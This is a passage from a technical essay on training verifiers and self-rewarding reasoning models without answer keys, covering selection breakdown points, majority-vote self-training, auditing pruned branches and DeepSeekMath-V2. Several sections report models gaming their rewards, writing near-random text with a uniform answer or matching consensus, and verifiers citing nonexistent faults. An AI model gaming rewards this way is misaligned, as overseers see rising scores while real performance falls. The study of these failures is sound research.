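which keeps falling as *p* approaches 0. A successor that fits the label closely will reject the branch with near certainty, although nobody has learned anything new about it. Training on the original score of 0.45 would preserve the doubt, but it wouldn't correct the error.

An imperfect copy of the verifier may be more accurate than the verifier itself. If the 6 false prunes were accidents, and those branches look much like the 24 viable ones the verifier kept, a successor that learns the general pattern may keep them. It would then agree with the verifier on 94% of branches and be correct on 90%. If the successor instead pruned 6 more viable branches, it would also agree on 94% but be correct on only 78%. The developer can't tell these cases apart without an outside check.

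### When imperfect selection still helps

A verifier can choose useful training data for the policy even if it learns nothing from its own decisions. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) works out how accurate the selection has to be. *Model collapse* is the decline in performance that can follow when models train on text or answers generated by other models.

Let *p* be the share of generated examples that are wrong. The verifier keeps a right example with probability *φ* and a wrong one with probability *ψ*. Right examples outnumber wrong ones in the selected data when (1 − *p*)*φ* is greater than *pψ*, which means that *p* must be below

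$$p_\star = \frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}$$

The paper proves that in a simple two-class problem with unlimited data, a model trained on the selected examples becomes perfectly accurate if *p* is below this breakdown point, but predicts the wrong class every time if *p* is above it.

If viable branches count as correct, the verifier in the example has *φ* = 24/30 = 0.8 and *ψ* = 10/70, or about 0.14, which gives a breakdown point of about 0.85. The pool's error rate of 0.70 is below that, so selection works. Without selection, the breakdown point would be 0.5, and the same pool would be too inaccurate to learn from.

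This formula can understate the harm from false prunes because it includes only the rates at which right and wrong examples survive. With 10 dead branches in the selected set, the verifier could prune 19 of the 30 viable ones and still leave a majority of good examples. But unlimited data can replace the lost examples only if the survivors cover the same kinds of problem. If all 19 lost branches used geometry, more algebra wouldn't replace them. The formula also treats wrong examples as votes for one opposite answer, although a line of reasoning can go wrong in many ways.

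Feng and colleagues tested the idea on a small transformer that calculates the eigenvalues of matrices, which a program can easily check. A new model trained on 10 million unselected answers did worse than the original, which had learned from only 200,000 correct examples. Selecting the answers with a perfect verifier nearly doubled the accuracy. New models began to beat the original once the verifier rejected roughly half of the wrong answers, which corresponds to a breakdown point of about 0.65. These verifiers never rejected a right answer, so the experiment measures the harm from missed errors but not from false prunes.

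The team also had models select from their own output, which helped on only one of two tasks. On the eigenvalues, the model's most likely answer was right 20.2% of the time. Among 50 candidates it generated for each matrix, at least one was right 60.4% of the time, but the one it rated most likely was right only 19.2% of the time. On news summaries, a Llama 2 model improved after training on the summaries of its own that it rated most likely. Selection by a Llama 3 model, which wrote better summaries itself, worked about as well as random selection.

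The success with summaries is weak support for letting a model judge its own branches in tree search. In the summary experiment, the model chose which articles to learn from, and many of them were new to it. In the eigenvalue experiment, it chose among answers to one question, which is much closer to choosing among branches.

Calculating the breakdown point also requires examples with known answers, because *φ* and *ψ* are the survival rates of right and wrong answers. If nobody can check any outcome, a developer can't tell which side of the breakdown point the training data is on.

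### Five rounds of self-training

These calculations cover one round of selection. If a developer repeats the cycle, the result depends heavily on whether later verifiers inherit earlier mistakes.

Suppose each round's verifier repeats all previous false prunes and also wrongly prunes 20% of the remaining viable branches. The losses compound, as they do over repeated checks in a single search, so after five rounds only 0.8⁵, or 33%, of the viable branches remain, about 10 of the original 30. If the search still keeps the same 10 dead branches, slightly less than half of the selected set is viable, and the data has crossed the breakdown point. In searches on new problems, the same calculation applies to the kinds of branch that the system has learned to avoid.

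The 20% per round is an assumption for illustration. Other assumptions give very different results:

| What happens in later rounds | Viable branches kept after five rounds |
|---|---|
| Old false prunes persist and each round adds more | 10 of 30 (33%) |
| Each verifier copies the original decisions exactly | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Each verifier judges every branch afresh with independent errors, and the majority of the five verdicts decides | 28 of 30 (94%) |

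Independent errors give the best result because the vote discards a viable branch only when at least three of the five judgments are wrong. The same vote would reduce the number of dead branches kept from 10 to about 2. But a verifier trained on its predecessor's decisions doesn't make independent errors, and a policy trained to avoid pruned steps will propose them less often. Both effects bring the system closer to the case in the first row.

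### Rewarding the majority answer

Several teams have tried self-training of this kind on mathematics, where they could hide the answer key during training and use it afterwards to measure the result. The most common method samples many solutions to a problem and treats the most frequent answer as correct. Solutions that reach this answer get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. Training then makes the outvoted solutions less likely even though no one has found a fault in them, much as a negative label does for a pruned branch.

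For a single problem, rewarding the majority answer can only strengthen what the model already tends to answer. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this reward drives the probability of the model's initially most likely answer to 1, whether that answer is right or wrong. For example, after refuting explanation A, a model might name B half the time, C a third of the time and D otherwise. B would usually win the vote, and training would eventually eliminate C and D, even if C were true.

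Over many problems, the results are much better than this suggests, at least at first. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model on the majority answer from 32 attempts at each problem. They used three separate training sets and tested the model on other competition problems. With each set, the model's average accuracy peaked at roughly double its starting value. With two of the sets, it matched a model trained on the correct answers. With the third, a harder set of 17,398 problems called DAPO, it reached about 75% of such a model's final performance.

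The DAPO run collapsed after about 400 to 600 training steps, when accuracy on the test problems fell sharply and the reward jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This earned a high reward because the reward depended only on whether the model's solutions agreed with one another. A developer without an answer key would have seen the run's highest scores just as the model stopped solving problems.

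Other experiments found similar failures. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), all three self-rewarding baselines collapsed on both training sets. In one case, the model reasoned correctly and then gave "0" as its final answer to match the consensus. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models with either majority voting or a reward for the model's own confidence. On science questions, a general Qwen model collapsed with both rewards. On mathematics problems, a Qwen model specialised in mathematics remained stable with majority voting but collapsed after about 200 steps with the confidence reward.

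Shafayat and colleagues found ways to delay or prevent the collapse. One was to take all the majority answers from the original model and never update them, which resembles the second row of the table. The wrong labels remained, but the model could no longer create new ones by making its answers more alike. Training was much more stable and reached similar accuracy. Training on only the easiest third of the DAPO problems also delayed the collapse, and the team could identify those problems without an answer key by measuring how strongly the model's answers agreed.

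A training run on just 30 competition problems didn't collapse in accuracy either, although the model ended up giving the same answer each time it attempted nearly any given problem. The team's explanation is that once all its answers to a problem agree, they earn the same reward and training has nothing left to reinforce. With thousands of fresh problems, training keeps rewarding agreement, and the easiest way for the model to earn that reward becomes giving the same answer to every problem.

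Despite these failures, training on self-judged labels can work. A single round of Chain of Preference Optimization raised accuracy without an answer key. The risk of failure grows when the model keeps changing the labels it is trained on.

### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

The early gains are still puzzling if a majority vote can only repeat the model's favourite answer. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) explain them by looking at many problems together. Each training step combines the adjustments from a batch of problems and applies the total to one shared set of parameters. In their measurements, a problem's own adjustment accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. A wrong label on one problem therefore matters little unless wrong labels on other problems push the model in the same direction.

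Random errors mostly cancel. Suppose each correct reward *r*, which is 0 or 1, gets reversed with probability *ε*. The average reward becomes

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,r + \varepsilon\,(1-r) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,r$$

Training compares each solution with the others for the same problem, so the constant *ε* drops out. With 20% of labels reversed, the expected adjustment has the right direction but is 60% as large as it would be with correct labels. The noise shrinks relative to this adjustment as the batch grows. If 100 wrong labels each push the model by one unit, their combined push is about 10 units when the directions are unrelated and 100 when they are the same.

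Wilson and colleagues tested this on a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters. They compared the expected adjustment from faulty rewards with the adjustment from correct ones, on a scale from 1 (same direction) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (opposite direction). For the shared errors, they reversed the labels on the longest correct solutions and the shortest wrong ones.

| Share of labels reversed | Reversed at random | Reversed by the length rule |
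|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 31% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Values slightly above 1 come from measurement error. Random reversals left the expected adjustment pointing in the right direction. The same share of reversals under the length rule turned it well away from that direction, and slightly against it when the share was 31%. The majority vote gave the wrong reward to 7.5% of solutions and scored 0.997, so its errors behaved like random ones.

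This lets correct answers to some problems help with others. The team trained a four-billion-parameter model for 20 steps and tested it on 134 of the hardest problems in a separate set. The original model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of them. After training on majority votes, the model got 13 of those right, about three times as many as expected from resampling the original model.

Training on correct labels still did better. On a broader set of 500 problems, it raised single-answer accuracy by 26.2 points, compared with 23.7 for majority-vote training. Majority-vote training raised the accuracy of a vote among 64 answers only from 74.7% to 77.2%, while training on correct labels raised it to 84.5%. Most of the gain from majority-vote training therefore came from making single answers match what the model could already find by voting. *TTRL*, an earlier method, reported a much larger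 rise in voting accuracy on the same 500 problems, from 66.4% to 85.2%, with a different Qwen model.

The cancellation may also weaken over time. Over nine training steps, the errors accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would. The runs were too short to explain the collapses that Shafayat and colleagues saw after hundreds of steps. Qwen models also sometimes improve even when the reward has nothing to do with correctness.

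The two teams also reached different conclusions about fixed labels. Wilson and colleagues found that majority answers from the original model were much less useful than fresh votes for guiding a later version, even though they were nearly as accurate. Shafayat and colleagues found that fixed labels did about as well over a long run and prevented the collapse. Both could be true if fresh labels make each step more useful but also let the model drift towards answers that agree, whether or not they are correct.

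The effect of a verifier's mistakes in pruning branches depends on whether they have a common cause. If it misjudges an unusual step on one problem and an awkward sentence on another, the errors may largely cancel across a big batch. But if it scores geometric reasoning too low on every problem, the errors add up, and a bigger batch only repeats them. Searching the same problems in every round can have a similar effect, because the same errors recur.

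A learned verifier is more likely than a majority vote to have such consistent preferences. Wilson and colleagues found that an existing reward model's errors shared a direction across problems. The reward model's overall score was still 0.982, so the immediate damage was small. But it hadn't been trained on its own decisions, and the measurement covered only the start of training. The experiment doesn't show what would happen after several rounds in which a verifier's preferences determined which branches survived and what its successor learned about the rest.

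## Correcting the verifier without an answer key

If a verifier scores geometric reasoning too low on every problem, we can't detect this error from its decisions alone. Correcting the verifier requires outside information, such as an expert's judgement or a measurement. The available corrections use different sources, and each source supports some labels better than others.

### Auditing a sample of pruned branches

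The most direct way to correct the verifier is to go back to some of the pruned branches and check whether they were viable. An expert might finish an abandoned argument by hand, or a technician might try a repair that the search had dropped. Checking every branch would usually take too much work, so the developer picks some at random.

Suppose a search is ten times the size of the earlier example, with 1,000 branches. It prunes 660 of them, and 60 of those are viable, though the developer doesn't know this. Each pruned branch has a 10% chance of being audited. The auditor examines 66 branches and finds 6 viable ones. Each audited branch represents ten pruned ones, so the estimate is 60 viable branches among the 660.

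The general method is *inverse-probability weighting*. If branch *i* had a chance *π*ᵢ of selection, and *v*ᵢ is 1 when the auditor finds it viable and 0 otherwise, the estimated number of viable branches is

$$\hat V = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{audited}} \frac{v_i}{\pi_i}$$

The standard error here is √(6 × 0.9 / 0.1²), or about 23, so two standard errors either way gives a range of roughly 14 to 106 viable branches pruned. If checks on the kept branches found 240 viable ones, the verifier wrongly pruned between 6% and 31% of all viable branches. That range is wide, but without the audit the figure could have been anything from 0% to 73%.

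Branches don't all need the same chance of being audited. Suppose 160 of the pruned branches scored just below the cutoff and include 50 of the viable ones, while the other 500 scored far below it and include 10. Auditing a quarter of the first group and a twentieth of the second takes 65 audits and lowers the standard error to about 18. Each viable branch found in the first group counts as 4, and each one found in the second counts as 20. Chang and Wiens warn that very small chances make the estimate unstable, because a viable branch with a 1% chance of selection adds 100 to the total if it is selected.

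A zero chance of being audited is worse, because no weight can correct for it. If the developer never audits the 300 lowest-scoring branches, the estimate covers only the other 360, and a verifier trained on the audited cases has to extrapolate to the rest. De-Arteaga and colleagues give the example of New Hampshire, where a defendant arrested for murder may be ineligible for bail, so the records may contain no released murder defendants. A search with a fixed cutoff leaves the same gap. A small random audit closes the gap if it can include even the branches that look hopeless.

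The audited branches can also train the next verifier, with each branch's loss multiplied by the same weight, 1/*π*. The auditor's mistakes affect both the estimate and the training. Suppose the auditor misses 20% of the 60 viable branches and passes 5% of the 600 dead ones. Auditing all 660 would then produce 48 true finds and 30 false ones, for an estimate of 78. A larger sample would tend to bring the estimate closer to 78, and the standard error would not reflect this bias. The developer could use the auditor's error rates to correct the estimate to 60, but measuring those rates requires some branches whose true status is known. If the auditor is the verifier that did the pruning, it will reject all 66 sampled branches again and the estimate will be zero.

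### Labels for branches nobody has settled

After the audit, 594 pruned branches still have no result. The safest treatment is to leave them out of the verifier's training.

The audit does support a weaker kind of label for them. Its range of 14 to 106 viable branches out of 660 means that between 2% and 16% of the pruned branches are viable. If *p̄* is the verifier's average prediction for the group, and *l* and *u* are the ends of the range, training can minimise

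$$\max(0,\; l-\bar p,\; \bar p-u)^2$$

The loss is zero while the average stays inside the range, so the verifier can still rate one branch at 40% and another near zero. If the average drops below 2%, training pushes it back up. Negative labels on all 594 branches would keep pushing the average towards zero.

Chang and Wiens fill the gap differently, for medical records that count untested patients as healthy. Their method first trains a model on tested patients only, then uses the model's own estimates as provisional labels for everyone else. For an untested patient with a provisional label *Q*, training adds the term

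$$-\,Q\log(1-\hat y\,\hat t)$$

to the ordinary loss, where *ŷ* is the new estimate that the patient is ill and *t̂* is the estimated chance that a doctor would have ordered the test. This lowers the estimate most for the kinds of patient whom doctors test often, because their illnesses are overrepresented among the recorded positives. On simulated data and on a task of recognising sepsis from clinical records, the method reduced the differences in performance between groups while keeping overall accuracy competitive.

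The new information is the causal assumption that group membership affects who gets tested, but that the patient's other recorded features are enough to predict the illness. In a search that keeps algebraic branches more readily than equally good geometric ones, a similar correction would lower the scores of pruned algebraic branches more than those of pruned geometric ones. The correction can't help below a fixed cutoff, because *t̂* is zero there, so the extra term disappears and the verifier's guess doesn't change.

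### Checking the refutation instead of the answer

A refutation can sometimes be checked even when the conclusion can't. Suppose a branch relies on the claim that *n*² + *n* + 41 is prime for every whole number *n*. Setting *n* to 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41, so the claim is false and gets a negative validity label. The branch may still be viable, because the argument might only need values of *n* below 40, for which the claim is true.

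The same kind of check works on explanations. *GEAR* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) evaluates proposed explanations that can run as programs, without determining which one is correct. In one example, the inputs 1, 10 and 100 all give the output 1. "Reverse the digits", "divide the number by itself" and "always answer 1" all fit these observations. "Double the number" turns 1 into 2, so it is wrong whatever the true rule is.

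Across 1,500 problems and nine language models, He and colleagues found that grading against a single reference answer marks about 80% of equally plausible explanations as wrong. Labeling every explanation that differs from the adopted one as negative would make the same mistake. Checking explanations against the observations still removes many of them, because those produced by models with around 70 billion parameters fitted only about 20% of the time. He and colleagues also trained models without reference answers, rewarding explanations for fitting the observations and for differing from one another. Accuracy rose on standard tests too, although the design doesn't isolate how much of the gain came from the consistency check.

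In research, the refutation is often a failed experiment. *ROOT* (2026) describes a system that searches for reward functions to produce a behaviour the user requested. One model proposes the next experiment after reading which hypotheses have failed. A second model, the critic, must check the proposer's claims against measurements and the records of earlier experiments, and retrieve specific records to support its objections. This adds outside evidence as long as the critic relies on the measurements and doesn't just give another opinion about the proposer's text. However, under the system's instructions, a branch also counts as "stuck" once two of its children have brought no improvement. A label should record this as a reason to spend the budget elsewhere, not as a refutation.

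*Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) reports that failed experiments improved an automated researcher's later proposals. On a web-search task, the successful design came after several failed or partly successful ones had shown that the system was considering too few candidate answers. The paper also notes that the best designs often appeared in the middle or later part of a run. This is weak evidence on its own, since even if the attempts were independent and did not improve over time, the best one would fall in the second half about half the time. A failed experiment also refutes only the version that ran, because a bug or a poor setting may have caused the failure.

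### A second judge

When nothing outside the text can be tested, a developer can ask a second judge. The benefit depends on whether the judges make different mistakes. The verifier in the running example wrongly rejects 20% of viable branches and wrongly accepts one in seven dead ones. Suppose a second judge has the same error rates, and the developer labels a branch only when the two agree. For 1,000 branches, 300 of them viable, the expected results are:

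| Judges | Negative labels | Of these, wrong | Positive labels | Of these, wrong | Unlabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 660 | 60 | 340 | 100 | 0 |
| Two, with independent errors | 526 | 12 | 206 | 14 | 268 |
| Two, with identical errors | 660 | 60 | 340 | 100 | 0 |

If the two judges make independent errors, the false negative labels fall from 60 to 12, but about a quarter of the branches are left unlabelled. All 60 false negatives remain if the judges make identical errors. The judges with identical errors agree on every branch, compared with 73% for the independent pair, so a developer who chose judges for their high agreement would pick the pair that doesn't help. Two copies of a model, or two models trained on the same labels, are likely to fall between these two cases.

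### DeepSeekMath-V2

Mathematical proofs are good for testing a second judge because many have no final answer to compare with a key. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to read a problem and a proof, describe any faults and score the proof. A complete and rigorous proof scores 1, a generally sound one with small errors or omissions scores 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one scores 0.

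The labels came from people. The team collected 17,503 competition problems that call for proofs, had a language model write candidate proofs, and asked mathematical experts to score a random selection. Because the selection was random, it could include proofs that a verifier would have rejected. If the expert's score is *s* and the verifier's is *s′*, the verifier earns

$$1-|s'-s|$$

provided that it follows the required format.

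The verifier can still get this reward by correctly scoring a bad proof 0 while citing a fault that doesn't exist. To fix this, the experts also graded a set of the verifier's written criticisms, and the team trained a *meta-verifier* to predict those grades. The meta-verifier assesses whether the alleged faults exist and whether they justify the score. Its grade, from 0 to 1, multiplies the verifier's reward, so a correct score based on a nonexistent fault can receive no reward.

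The average grade of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores remained as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier supplied both these grades and the reward used to train the verifier. Some of the rise could therefore come from criticisms that get higher grades from the meta-verifier without being better founded.

Shao and colleagues then used the verifier to train a model that writes proofs. The model writes a proof, reviews it and scores it, and its total reward is

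$$0.76\,R_{\text{proof}} + 0.24\,R_{\text{review}}$$

The first part of the reward is the verifier's score for the proof. The second depends on whether the model's own score matches the verifier's and whether its criticisms are valid. A fatally flawed proof earns 0.24 if the model reviews it accurately and 0 if the model claims it is perfect. The model thus gets credit for correctly reporting that its attempt failed, but none for the attempt itself.

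As the proofs improved, the verifier needed new labels, and the team automated the labelling. For each new proof, the verifier writes several independent analyses, and the meta-verifier checks each one that reports a fault several times. An analysis passes if a majority of these checks confirm the fault. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score pass, the proof receives that score. If no analysis finds a genuine fault, the proof receives a score of 1. The team discards unsettled proofs or sends them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced human ones entirely, and the paper reports that they agreed well with expert judgement in quality checks.

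A low score rests on stronger evidence than a score of 1. A low score requires a specific fault that survived a check, whereas a score of 1 means only that the search found no faults. If each analysis had an independent 5% chance of noticing a subtle gap, 64 analyses would all miss it only about 4% of the time. But all 64 will miss it if the verifier has never learned to recognise that kind of gap.

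For the hardest problems, the system started with 64 proofs, wrote 64 analyses of each, and revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. Mathematical experts then graded the highest-scoring proofs:

| Competition | Result | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on another | 73.8% |
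| Putnam 2024 (undergraduate) | 11 of 12 solved, minor errors in the other | 98.3% |

The Putnam score of 118 out of 120 exceeded the best human score of 90. Because people graded these proofs, the results are much stronger evidence than the paper's comparisons on 91 in-house problems, which its own verifier graded. They show that a verifier trained this way can guide a search to correct proofs on difficult problems. How many valid proofs the verifier rejected is unknown, since the experts graded only the proofs it rated highest. The method still depends on its early human labels, and experts know how to judge competition problems.

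### Learning from experts who agree

Asking several experts about every branch is expensive, and existing records often contain only one expert's decision per case. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, estimate agreement from such records. They train a model to predict the experts' decisions, then calculate how much each expert's past decisions influence each prediction. If the model gives one decision a probability close to 1, and that probability doesn't depend on just one or two experts, they infer that the experts would agree and use the recorded decision as the label if it matches the prediction. In all other cases they use the observed outcome.

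This method could supply labels for pruned branches, where outcomes are missing. But De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that it's impossible to tell from the records alone whether a consensus is correct or a shared error, and that the model would learn any shared bias.

The method resists milder biases. With a margin of 5%, it accepts a consensus only where experts make the same decision about 95% of the time. If mathematicians reject 80% of unfamiliar geometric arguments, the method won't turn that tendency into a label. But if they reject 97%, all the rejected arguments may get negative labels, including any that were viable, and only the accepted 3% keep their observed outcomes. The paper suggests comparing how often the model favours different groups as a warning sign, but a difference between groups doesn't show whether the experts are biased or right. An audit that deliberately includes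 some of the arguments everyone rejects would be more informative, if the auditor can judge them without relying on the same belief.

### Training where answers are known

A developer can also train a verifier on problems with answer keys and use it on problems without them. The correct labels then come from outside the verifier, but how much they help on the new problems depends on how similar the mistakes are in both sets of problems.

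That assumption can fail even within mathematics. Shao and colleagues say that models trained to reach correct final answers still often write invalid proofs and accept flawed ones as valid, so the researchers collected expert labels for proofs.

Results outside mathematics are also discouraging. When Li and colleagues tested a mathematics-trained process reward model on logic grids, number puzzles and planning, it flagged only 9% of the unsupported deductions that reviewers confirmed. Their own method flagged 80% while marking the same share of the text, but it could use an exact program for each puzzle.

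A training method that works in one domain may not work in another either. In *CodePRM*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2025) used the usual method from mathematics to train a verifier to score the reasoning behind computer programs. Choosing among finished solutions by its scores worked no better than choosing by random scores. They then gave the verifier the resulting program and its test results along with the reasoning, and trained it to predict the share of hidden tests passed by programs generated from each step. This version did substantially better. Descriptions of an algorithm are often too abstract to show where the program will go wrong, and the test results supplied evidence that the reasoning lacked.

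Knowing the answer may not be enough to judge the steps. In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qiu and Agarwal (2026) gave three Qwen models worked solutions to mathematics problems. On hard problems, the solutions raised accuracy from under 3% to between 41% and 64%. The models also became much better at reaching a correct result when continuing from another attempt's mistake. But when asked whether a partial solution was correct so far, they flagged only 13% to 25.5% of the faulty ones. These figures are slightly worse because some unreadable responses counted as errors. A model can evidently use a solution to work around a mistake without recognising it, so training a good solver doesn't automatically produce a good verifier.

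There is a deeper problem with transferring a verifier from puzzles to open-ended work. Li and colleagues limit their method to tasks with verifiable answers and a finite set of possibilities. They write that in open-ended reasoning, mathematical proof and agent tasks, "the notion of a viable branch is not well defined". A puzzle position either leads to a solution or doesn't, but a line of historical research may lead to several defensible conclusions, and no program can list them all. A verifier trained on puzzles would still output a value for that line, but the number would have no clear meaning. Validity labels are safer to transfer, because it is meaningful in both settings to ask whether a conclusion follows from its premises.

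Before relying on transfer, a developer can test it on the closest problems that have answers. To test a verifier meant for diagnosing machine faults, a technician could plant known faults in spare machines, run the search without revealing them, and count how often the verifier prunes the true explanation. This measures false prunes directly, though planted faults may be easier to recognise than faults that develop in use.

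### The fault that nobody confirms

Now suppose the customer scraps the faulty machine before anyone can try a repair. The search refuted A, adopted B, never expanded C and stopped halfway through D. No one will ever know the true cause, but the corrections still determine which labels the developer can justify.

A can have a low value label if someone other than the model has checked the refutation. The label shouldn't be exactly zero unless the test is infallible. Suppose the test always counts against A when A is false, but also does so 5% of the time when A is true. The probability of A then falls from 0.4 to

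$$\frac{0.4\times0.05}{0.4\times0.05+0.6}\approx 0.03$$

A second test with independent errors of the same size would lower it to about 0.002, but repeating the measurement with the same faulty meter might not lower it at all.

C can't have a negative label, because the only thing against it is the verifier's low score, and the refutation of A raised C's probability from 0.2 to about 0.32. That figure depends on the starting probabilities. If a technician could only say that C's starting probability was between 0.1 and 0.3, with A's still at 0.4, C's probability would now be between 0.16 and 0.48. A developer who doesn't trust the starting probabilities at all should leave C unlabelled.

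| Explanation | Defensible value label | Basis | Labels for the written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | about 0.03 | a checked refutation | good, if the test was sound |
| C | none, or a range such as 0.16–0.48 | starting probabilities only | no steps to label |
| D | none, or a range such as 0.08–0.32 | starting probabilities only | finished steps, each judged for validity |

D's range assumes a starting probability between 0.05 and 0.2.

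B's adoption doesn't justify a positive label either, since B's probability is only about 0.48. Of the preference pairs that the search would produce, only B over A is supported by a test. Training on the others as firm preferences would teach the verifier a technician's initial guess. If the developer can do one more piece of work on the records, expanding C would be a good choice. A checked refutation of C, as reliable as the one of A, would raise B's probability to about 0.70 and give C its first negative label backed by evidence.
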